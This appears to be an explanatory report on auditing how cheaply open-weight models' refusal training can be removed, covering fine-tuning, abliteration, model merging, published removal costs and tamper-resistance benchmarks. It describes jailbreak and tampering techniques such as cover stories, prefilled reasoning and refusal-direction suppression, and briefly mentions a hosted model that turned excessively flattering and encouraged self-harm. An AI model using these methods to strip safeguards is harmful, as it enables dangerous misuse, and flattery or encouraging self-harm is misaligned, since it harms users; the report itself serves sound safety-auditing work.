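# Auditing how easily an open-weight model's safeguards can be removed before it is published

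## What are the safeguards in an open-weight model, and how can they be lost?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. People who download it can undo that training, sometimes without meaning to. Auditors of these safeguards try to remove the model's refusals before publication, and record what that required and how capable the model was afterwards. They do this to learn what strangers will be able to do with the model while its developer can still decide not to publish it.

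### What a downloader receives

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are good enough. The weights hold everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and the habit of refusing requests for bomb-making instructions. People who use a hosted model send text to the company's computers and get text back, without access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, but the training data and training code are seldom released with such models. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of them in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

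Anyone who has the file can run the model on private hardware, without sending data to anyone, and pay only for the computing. They can also train it further, say for a minority language or for medical note-taking. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so published weights let people study and build on systems they could never afford to make. Some safety research is impossible without published weights. These large benefits are why never publishing is not an obvious answer.

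Leading open-weight models are also strong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

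The access that lets a hospital adapt a model also lets anyone else tamper with it, that is, change its weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safeguards. They don't need permission, and the developer cannot see them do it.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have apologised and published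 a better one, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

Bengio and colleagues regard taking a model down from such a site as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The publisher of an open-weight model can also only offer a corrected version when it finds a flaw and hope that people adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one.

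Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If a company underestimates the misuse of its hosted model, it finds out from its logs and tightens the controls. After publishing a model's weights, it may never learn of the misuse, and it can no longer tighten the controls if it does.

### Safeguards around the model and safeguards inside it

A model's host can use several kinds of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists model-level safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests; system-level safeguards, such as monitoring conversations live; access safeguards, which reserve riskier functions for vetted users; and maintenance safeguards, which means quickly fixing newly found weaknesses. Only the model-level safeguards are contained in the weights, and the institute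 considers the rest largely infeasible once the weights are published.

Some developers publish a filter alongside the model, but the filter is a separate program, and anyone running the model can choose not to use it. Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools trivial. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that removable filters still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give honest companies something to build into their products. OpenAI warns in its *gpt oss model card* that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. Against someone who has the weights and wants harmful output, however, only safeguards inside the model can help.

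Two different safeguards can keep a model from giving a user a dangerous answer: refusal, where the model has learned the material but has also learned to refuse to provide it, and ignorance, where it never learned the material. The gpt-oss models had some of both. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained them to refuse unsafe requests and had also filtered the training data, especially for hazardous biological knowledge.

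An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains only the knowledge and capabilities the refusals were blocking, which may be little. Ignorance that dates from the original training is hard to reverse because, as Tse and colleagues argue, a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired (though they can still give it the missing documents and ask it to work from those). Casper and colleagues report that developers find it difficult to create ignorance later by removing knowledge the model has already absorbed.

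In a small experiment, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models step by step with their base versions, the models from before they were trained to follow instructions. Scores on a test of toxic language worsened to roughly the level of the base model, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed; for one of the models they stayed between 60 and 62 percent throughout. Producing toxic language is not the same as complying with dangerous requests, so the result bears on refusal only by analogy. Still, it is what one would expect if good behaviour is a comparatively thin layer over knowledge the model already had.

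Thinking Machines, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot treat refusal as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

### Three ways to remove refusals

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It changes the model's weights and requires suitable examples, some skill, and computing power that grows with the size of the model. It can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that an image-reading model fine-tuned on a narrow set of pictures described a skydiving scene unrelated to the image it was given.

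Abliteration suppresses the internal signal linked to refusal, without further training. It therefore needs far less computing than fine-tuning, though it requires access to the model's inner workings. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one "direction", a pattern in the numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core. Suppressing that core also weakened refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question too vague to answer. A model altered in this way may well make up an answer where it previously said it could not help.

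Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. It takes little compute because it requires only arithmetic on existing weights, not training. If one of the original models lacks safeguards, the merged model can lack them too. It is hard to predict what a merge will damage. When *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model specialised in refusing with one specialised in classification, the refusals survived but most of the ability to classify was lost. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), safety may also vary with the merged model's level of ability, which suggests that an audit of the original models provides little information about the merged model's safety.

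The damage matters to an audit because a model that answers every harmful request with nonsense poses little danger. Auditors therefore consider both the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, and the utility loss, which is the fall in its score on ordinary ability tests after the change. An attacker wants a high compliance rate with a small utility loss.

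### Losing refusals by accident

A model can lose its safeguards without anyone intending it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless material, producing 138 versions. The compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

Fine-tuning on general instruction-following examples usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After the lighter of two forms of fine-tuning on general instructions, it complied with between 34 and 59 percent, and after the heavier form with up to 84 percent. On mathematics or medicine, it stayed below 2 percent. But the pattern had exceptions. In another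 model, the mathematics problems alone raised compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points. Chance also had a large effect, as runs that differed only in their random starting point produced compliance rates up to 26 percentage points apart.

To find out what fine-tuning had removed, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the states at the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with nearly 92 percent of the harmful requests. The models still contained the information that a request was harmful, even though they refused less. Cao and colleagues caution that this result does not show whether the models use that information. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026)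 reaches a similar account by a different approach. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal, and that this explains both why refusals are fragile and why they are recoverable.

Lost refusals can be restored, which helps a company that has weakened its own chatbot by mistake but does nothing to stop someone who wants to remove them. If a business can lose half its model's refusals while training it to follow instructions better, an attacker who is trying to remove them probably won't find it very hard.

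### Removal cost

The removal difficulty of a model's safeguards is the least money, computing power, data, skill and time needed to bring refusals below a stated level while keeping the model useful.

The definition needs a stated level because getting a model to answer half of all harmful requests may be much easier than getting it to answer nearly all of them. It also needs the condition about usefulness, because otherwise the cheapest method would be to wreck the model. The word "least" is hard to satisfy, because testers can report only the cheapest method they found, and someone else may later find a cheaper one. A measured cost is therefore only an upper bound on the true cost.

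An auditor wants to know how much it would cost to remove a model's safeguards, because the cost indicates who could do it. It is already known that the safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. Testing so far supports this. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* reported that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried.

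Tse and colleagues sort the people who might want a model's safeguards removed into four tiers. Ordinary users modify nothing and rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and publicly available software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Safeguards that can be removed in a weekend on one machine stop only ordinary users, while those that would take a specialised team months to remove stop nearly everyone, at least at first.

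A single sum of money would be too crude a measure of how hard a model's safeguards are to remove. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Several of these correspond to what an attacker needs to remove the safeguards. Knowledge of the field does not, because someone may be able to strip the refusals from a model without knowing how to use its answers about pathogens.

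The components can also change independently. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU, describes how removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible within months. This could have happened without any change to the models, because other people had done the difficult part and shared it.

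The main problem with using removal cost to measure safety is that modified models can be shared. If removal costs $100,000, very few individuals would pay for it, but a determined group might. If that group posts its modified copy online, everyone else only has to download it. Tse and colleagues make the same observation about their tiers, noting that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release it again for ordinary users to run. The size of the largest models limits this somewhat, since running one takes expensive hardware. For other models, an auditor can use removal cost to judge who could first have an unsafe copy, but it is much less useful for judging who will have one a year later.

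How useful an audit of safeguard removal is to someone deciding on a release depends on two questions. The first is whether tests before publication can predict how hard removal will be afterwards. People who download the model can keep trying for as long as they like, using methods invented after the testers' few weeks of work. The second is whether an accurate prediction that removal will be hard would justify publishing the weights.

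An audit should also test what the model can do without its safeguards, because how hard they are to remove doesn't show how dangerous the model would be once they are gone. Thinking Machines made versions of its Inkling models that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models did. It then published the weights, knowing that others could remove the refusals too. A model with much stronger refusals might still be worse to release than Inkling if it had much more dangerous knowledge.

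## What has it cost to remove refusals in published tests?

The published cost of removing a model's refusals ranges from under fifty cents to several thousand dollars. Much of the variation comes from researchers counting different things toward the cost, though the models also differ in size and age.

The full cost of removing refusals includes renting chips, getting examples for fine-tuning, skilled labour, and the attempts that failed before one worked. An estimate should also account for any ability the model loses. None of the researchers below priced all of this. Most priced the computing, which is easy to find on an invoice and may well be the smallest item.

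### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

The most recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.AI built on a 700-billion-parameter base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI announced the model in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In September, Anthropic published an analysis by its own researchers; the American company sells access to competing closed models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique.

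*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's summary of the analysis, breaks that range down by technique. Anthropic's researchers tried three techniques, 50 times each. The model complied in 64 percent of trials when they told it that it was taking part in a security exercise, in 92 percent when they wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, and in every trial after abliteration.

Only the last of these figures concerns tampering. A cover story costs nothing and leaves the weights alone, so an attacker who doesn't mind failing about one time in three has no need to pay for removal. Auditors therefore can't rely on removal cost alone, because refusals that are expensive to remove still protect little if a paragraph of false context gets around them.

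Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards in place. But according to Vonk, the cover story was the only one of the three attacks they could try on Claude with a customer's access. Customers can neither write the opening of Claude's reasoning nor edit its weights. The comparison therefore reflects the access each company gives outsiders, and is no reason to think Claude's trained refusals would survive abliteration better than GLM-5.3's did. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, also points out that the conclusion suits Anthropic commercially.

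Anthropic was interested in GLM-5.3 because of its skill at hacking. In April 2026 the company had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build working cyberattacks without human help. In a test of building a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a set of 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent, Mythos Preview in 6 percent, and the previous GLM model in none. Anthropic's researchers also had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turn a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of attacks. The run took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

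Some evidence from outside the company supports these findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", though it placed the model about four months behind the best American ones. It scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1 percent on the same browser test where Anthropic counted 50 successes in 410 tries, or 12 percent. The centre took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

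Vonk puts the abliteration itself at about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models. The total comes to $2 an hour, about what it costs to rent a GPU, so it doesn't cover wages. Vonk adds that Anthropic expects a team experienced in this work to need far less computing, so much of the 2,200 hours probably went on finding out what worked. If so, this is the only cost given here that includes failed attempts, although nobody has itemised them.

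Afterwards the model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, where the original had refused more than 90 percent. The perfect score in the simulated tests is not necessarily a better result, because 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 94 percent. A model that still refuses 12 percent of requests would fail a strict standard for removal.

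The altered model did no worse on science questions. This does not show whether it could still write attacks as well as before, which was the ability that made GLM-5.3 a concern.

### What the early prices included

The lowest costs come from 2023 and 2024, when the models were smaller. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported spending less than $200 to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported doing the same to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for less than $2.50 and to an 8-billion-parameter one for less than 50 cents. Refusals could also be removed from the smaller model in half an hour on a cloud service's free allowance.

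The two prices for a 70-billion-parameter model, $200 and $2.50, differ eightyfold, but they don't cover the same things. Lermen and colleagues' $200 covered producing the training examples and renting a GPU. Volkov reused those examples along with another existing set, and the $2.50 covers only the GPU. Volkov and two of the three researchers on the Lermen paper worked at Palisade Research.

An itemised bill gives an idea of how much this matters. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, worked on a closed model, which OpenAI allowed them to fine-tune on its own computers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model to refuse.) They estimated the total at under $245:

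- about $135 for writing harmful requests
- about $45 for producing answers and discarding unsuitable ones
- about $63 for the fine-tuning

They would have reported $63 if they had counted costs as Volkov did. Their method would have put Volkov's price for the larger Llama closer to $180 than to $2.50, and almost none of that would have depended on the model.

Even Zhan and colleagues' cost estimate includes little labour. They priced undergraduate assistants' time writing requests at $17 an hour, then scaled up the total to cover requests borrowed from another paper. They left out their own time, though they devised the method and judged the results themselves. Neither Lermen and colleagues nor Volkov included any labour costs. At $50 an hour, three minutes of a programmer's time would cost as much as Volkov's whole GPU bill for the larger model.

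The published prices may be about right for people who already have the skill to remove refusals, because they don't have to pay anyone to do the work. For people without it, the missing skill was a bigger obstacle than the money, so a figure of $2.50 makes the job look far easier than it would have been.

None of the three reported costs includes failed attempts either. Volkov's paper was the third in a series, so earlier projects had already covered much of the cost of learning. Lermen and colleagues withheld their examples and exact method to make copying harder, so a newcomer in 2023 would have had to pay to repeat that part of the work.

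Some of the fall in price was real. Volkov estimates that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, for models with similar scores on a general-knowledge exam. The 2022 figure is rough. Volkov took the time another team had needed to teach a small model to follow instructions and scaled it up to a 65-billion-parameter model, which gives more than 200 hours. By 2024 an 8-billion-parameter model had reached a similar score, and removing its refusals took five minutes. The time fell by a factor of about 2,400, and the model's smaller size explains a factor of eight. Faster methods and chips would have to account for the rest.

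### What the money bought

The three teams' spending also produced somewhat different results. Lermen and colleagues wrote their own test of 783 harmful requests. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95 percent of them and the fine-tuned one 0.6 percent. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, had a person read the fine-tuned model's responses as well, and used the higher count.

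They also tested how far an attacker could reduce refusals without spending any money. On an older set of requests, a simple wording trick cut the original models' refusals from nearly all to between 35 and 55 percent. The $200 therefore paid for the rest of the reduction and for not having to repeat the trick in every conversation. GLM-5.3 shows much the same pattern three years later, with a free cover story achieving about two thirds of the reduction in refusals.

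Zhan and colleagues used a stricter test, which checked whether each answer gave useful information. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 94.9 percent after fine-tuning, though on only 59 requests. They then wrote 16 harder requests on subjects including malware and weapons. The fine-tuned model answered 10 immediately, but it refused the other 6 at first and answered them only after several turns of conversation. The main test had overstated how completely the refusals were gone, because its requests resembled the training examples. After Zhan and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI began filtering some harmful requests out of customers' training data, but the team's own examples still got through.

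Volkov used an automatic classifier that counts any attempt to answer as compliance, and warned that a model producing gibberish could therefore score well. The answers looked reasonable, but Volkov left measuring their quality to later work. The 8-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 4 to 96 percent for requests about chemical and biological harm, and from 18 to 87 percent for requests about cybercrime. The 70-billion-parameter model was laxer to begin with, and its compliance with cybercrime requests rose from 39 to 100 percent.

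Scores stayed flat or fell only for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Those requests count as successes only if the model recites the text correctly, which it may be unable to do even if it doesn't refuse. They therefore tested the model's memory rather than whether it would refuse, and the same could happen in any field where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

### How much ability the models lost

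The early studies all report little or no loss in capability. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 81.3 percent on a general-knowledge exam, against 82.0 for the original, and lost three points on a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model improved by a point on each of two tests.

Volkov also describes the loss as minimal, but the individual scores vary more than that suggests. After standard fine-tuning, the smaller Llama 3 fell from 76 to 68 percent on school mathematics and the larger one from 92 to 87. Some of this may be noise, because Volkov used shortened versions of the tests to save time. The smaller model also gained more than four points on a test of common sense, with no obvious reason why removing refusals would help. If that gain was due to chance, a loss of similar size could be too, so the eight-point drop is only weak evidence that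 removing refusals made the model worse at mathematics.

All of these models came from researchers who were trying to do the job well, but people who download a modified model get whatever its uploader made. One independent tester therefore compared an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, with the original. People had downloaded that copy about 216,000 times.

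The copy scored 83.8 percent on the general-knowledge exam, compared with 84.4 for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. It did clearly worse on a truthfulness test, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Its score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent on one version and from 58.3 to 51.4 on another.

The tester suggests that questions of this kind may be close to those the model would refuse, or that abliteration may have made the model more agreeable and so more likely to pick the popular answer. Either explanation would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that suppressing refusal also makes a model less likely to decline questions it cannot answer.

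The uploader had described the copy as a crude proof of concept, so abliteration may not have caused all of the loss. Volkov tested Llama 3 models that Arditi and colleagues had abliterated themselves, and truthfulness scores fell by only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The models and the versions of the test differ, so no firm conclusion is possible, but careless abliteration could plausibly lower scores by several points more than careful abliteration. In that case, an attacker could save some skilled labour by accepting a greater loss of ability.

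An auditor who ran only the general-knowledge exam would have concluded that the copy was as good as the original. But the copy was more likely to repeat popular errors, which could make it noticeably less useful to someone following its instructions for a dangerous task. None of the teams measured the loss of performance on dangerous tasks.

### The prices side by side

The table gives compliance rates before and after removal. For Volkov, the rates are ranges across six categories of request, excluding copyright, after standard fine-tuning. Where researchers reported refusals, every request that was not refused counts as compliance.

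| Test | Model and date | Money | Time | Compliance rate | Ability | Left out of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters, October 2023 | Under $200 | Not given | 5% to 99% | General knowledge 62% to 63% | Labour, failed attempts |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (closed), size not public, November 2023 | Under $245 | About an hour to write the first requests | 7% to 95% | General knowledge 82% to 81% | Researchers' own time, failed attempts |
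| Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion, July 2024 | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes | 0–23% to 86–97% | General knowledge 58% to 57%; mathematics 76% to 68% | Data, labour, failed attempts |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion, July 2024 | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes | 6–40% to 91–100% | General knowledge 72% to 74%; mathematics 92% to 87% | Data, labour, failed attempts |
| Anthropic's test, as told by Vonk | GLM-5.3, 700 billion, September 2026 | About $4,400 | About 2,200 GPU hours | Under 10% to 88–98% | No drop on science questions | Labour |
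| Public abliterated copy | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not measured | General knowledge 84% to 84%; truthfulness 40% to 35% | Everything except lost ability |

### Does a larger model cost more?

Volkov's two Llama models offer the cleanest comparison because Volkov used the same method and accounting for both. The larger model has about nine times as many parameters, and removing its refusals took nine times as long, so the computing required seems to rise roughly in proportion to model size. The amount of data need not rise, since the same collections of examples were used for both models.

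If that proportion held, a model of 700 billion parameters would take about seven and a half GPU hours and cost around $25. Vonk's figure for GLM-5.3 is nearly 300 times as many hours, which is especially surprising because Vonk used abliteration, which normally needs less computing than fine-tuning. Volkov also expected prices to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025.

Several things could explain the total. A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so every trial run occupies many of them at once, including the runs that fail. Anthropic may have included the computing it used to test the result. Or GLM-5.3's refusals may have been harder to remove, perhaps because of Z.AI's two weeks of extra work. We can't tell from a single total which of these explanations is right. If the hours went on trial and error, the next team will need far fewer, but if they went on overcoming stronger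 refusals, other developers might want to copy what Z.AI did.

The biggest change since 2023 is in what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Lermen and colleagues wrote that the models of their day had limited scope for misuse, and they expected later ones to be much more dangerous. Their $200 bought a ruder chatbot that gave some bad advice, while the $4,400 bought a model that could sometimes break into a browser unaided. The rise in price is small compared with that gain in capability, and one person could still afford it.

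Size makes more difference to who can use the modified model. An ordinary computer can run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but GLM-5.3 fills 141 files and needs data-centre hardware.

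## How is a model's resistance to removal measured?

Since 2025, researchers have built standard tests of tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate modification of the model. In most of these tests, the testers decide in advance how much effort to spend on removing the safeguard, then measure how harmful and how capable the model is afterwards. Fixing the effort in advance makes the results easier to compare than published removal costs, but it doesn't show how much removal would cost.

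### The order of an audit

Testers begin an audit by recording the untouched model's compliance rate and its scores on ordinary ability tests, so that they can later tell what tampering changed.

They then modify the model in several ways, because a single modification can badly understate what other people will achieve. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes an abliterated model that answered 55.5 percent of harmful requests, against 14.5 percent for the original. Someone else's publicly available abliterated copy of the same model answered 82.5 percent. The researchers wanted theirs to stop refusing legitimate questions about crimes, so unlike an auditor, they had no reason to push compliance as high as it would go. The modifications should also include fine-tuning on harmless data, because many people weaken a model's safeguards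 unintentionally.

Each method has settings that affect the result, so testers search over many variants of it. Software usually runs the search, trying one combination of settings, scoring the resulting model and using the score to choose the next combination. Chance also affects the result. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences against fine-tuning by running the same test three times with different random seeds. The harmfulness score for one defence, RepNoise, came out at 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is safer. The score for the other, BECON, stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise therefore looked safer in the first run, but BECON scored better in the other two.

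Finally, the testers repeat the compliance and ability tests on the modified versions. They should use requests that were not part of the search, because the modifications may work only on the requests used to find them. They should also collect several answers to each request, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that relying on a single answer misclassified 7.6 percent of requests, and recommends collecting at least three.

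Whether safeguards appear to be getting stronger can depend on which models, removal methods and test requests an auditor uses. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) abliterated an older and a newer model from each of five pairs, gave every method the same search budget, and counted how many of 972 fresh harmful requests the models still refused. After methods that suppress refusal directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After a newer method that doesn't rely on directions, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. In the Gemma pair, the newer model looked more resistant to the direction-based methods only because of requests for malicious code, and it looked less resistant on public test sets.

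### The worst score within a utility limit

The most direct measure of tamper resistance is the worst result that testers managed to produce. Write M for the original model, M′ for a modified version, H for a harmfulness score and U for a score on an ability test. With a limit of 10 percent on relative utility loss, the measure is:

worst-case harmfulness = the highest H(M′) among all tested versions with U(M′) ≥ 0.9 × U(M)

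The harmfulness score usually comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. Most earlier automated graders gave too much weight to whether the model was willing to answer and too little to the quality of the answer, so they tended to overstate how well methods of bypassing safeguards worked.

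*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It is the study behind the University of Waterloo's warning about such models. Some of the 21 were base models, and five had extra training meant to resist tampering.

The team used nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, to imitate an accident, and six fine-tuned it on harmful material. The ninth altered the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. The team ran 40 search trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, 6,720 in all. The ninth attack needed seven to eight times as much computation per run, so the team used one fixed version of it.

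Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and averages over malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had less safety to lose than the others.

A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with the kind of prompt that gets past a model's refusals, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful material averaged 0.81 or 0.82, depending on how much of the model it changed. An auditor who knew only the plain method would have reached nearly the same result, which suggests that for these models the choice among harmful fine-tuning methods matters less than running a proper search.

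Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. The table compares the larger models' scores with those of 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

| Model | Plain harmful fine-tuning | Jailbreak-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | Not compared |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Not tested |

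Greater size gave no protection, but tests of two models with one or two attacks are weak evidence about larger models in general. The biggest open-weight models now have about ten times as many parameters as the largest one tested.

#### Why the limit matters

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on utility loss and chose the version that scored as most harmful, Qwen3-8B's score on a general-knowledge and reasoning exam fell from 59 to 18 percent. Each question has ten options, so guessing would earn about 10 percent. That version would have agreed to almost any request but been little help with it. Under the 10 percent limit on utility loss, a version had to score at least 53 percent on the exam to count.

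The limit's reliability depends on the ability test used to apply it. The team used 560 exam questions, so a score of 59 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way, and chance could put a borderline version on either side of the limit. They also checked whether exam scores reflected performance on other tests. When tampering cut the exam score by at least 10 percent, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not correlate with exam scores, which is a problem because biology is one of the fields where an auditor most needs to know whether a tampered model still works.

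For abliteration, the limit may rarely rule anything out. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and no general-knowledge score moved by more than 2.1 points. Abliteration can still do damage that general-knowledge scores don't show. In the abliterated court model, those scores changed by a point at most while truthfulness fell by 7.1 points, much as it did in the public copy of Qwen3.5-27B. Some testers use a check that takes less computation, measuring only how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities for the first word of a reply. Young found that capping this shift did not limit how much ability the model lost.

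#### How defended models scored

The five defended models in the main test were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only one, TAR, did clearly better in the worst case than the undefended original, with 0.76 against 0.88. But before any attack, TAR scored about 18 percent on the ability exam, compared with about 45 percent for the original. This was partly because TAR often failed to answer in the requested format, but it still scored only 24 percent with a grader that allowed for this.

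Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, producing 21 more defended versions. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores below 10 percent and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. Ordinary training on the same data did similar damage for one of those two, so the defence itself may not be the cause.

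A weaker attack, with less training and far less harmful material, gave a much better impression. After the team had tuned one of the defences against it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07, where the undefended model scored 0.56. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every defence they tuned in this way still let harmfulness reach at least 0.82. A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little without a statement of how hard the testers tried. (Whether these defences could work better is a question about training, and a separate one.)

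#### What the worst score hides

Like a measurement of the resources needed for removal, a worst-case score reflects only the methods that the testers tried, and Hossain and colleagues tried neither abliteration nor merging. This omission makes little difference for models that already score 0.9, but if a future model scored 0.3, the first thing to check would be whether the untried methods changed the score.

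The score also depends on both whether a model refuses and how competent its answers are. After tampering, the base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters refused about equally often, 12 and 10 percent of the time. The smaller model looks more resistant because it averaged 0.76 under malicious attack, against 0.84 for the larger one, but its score was lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Similarly, the chat versions of Llama scored higher than the base versions mainly because they answered better.

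The utility limit doesn't detect damage caused by a defence, because it compares a tampered model with the version the attacker started from. If the defence has already ruined that version, the tampered model can pass easily. TAR's 0.76 doesn't look like progress once its exam score is taken into account.

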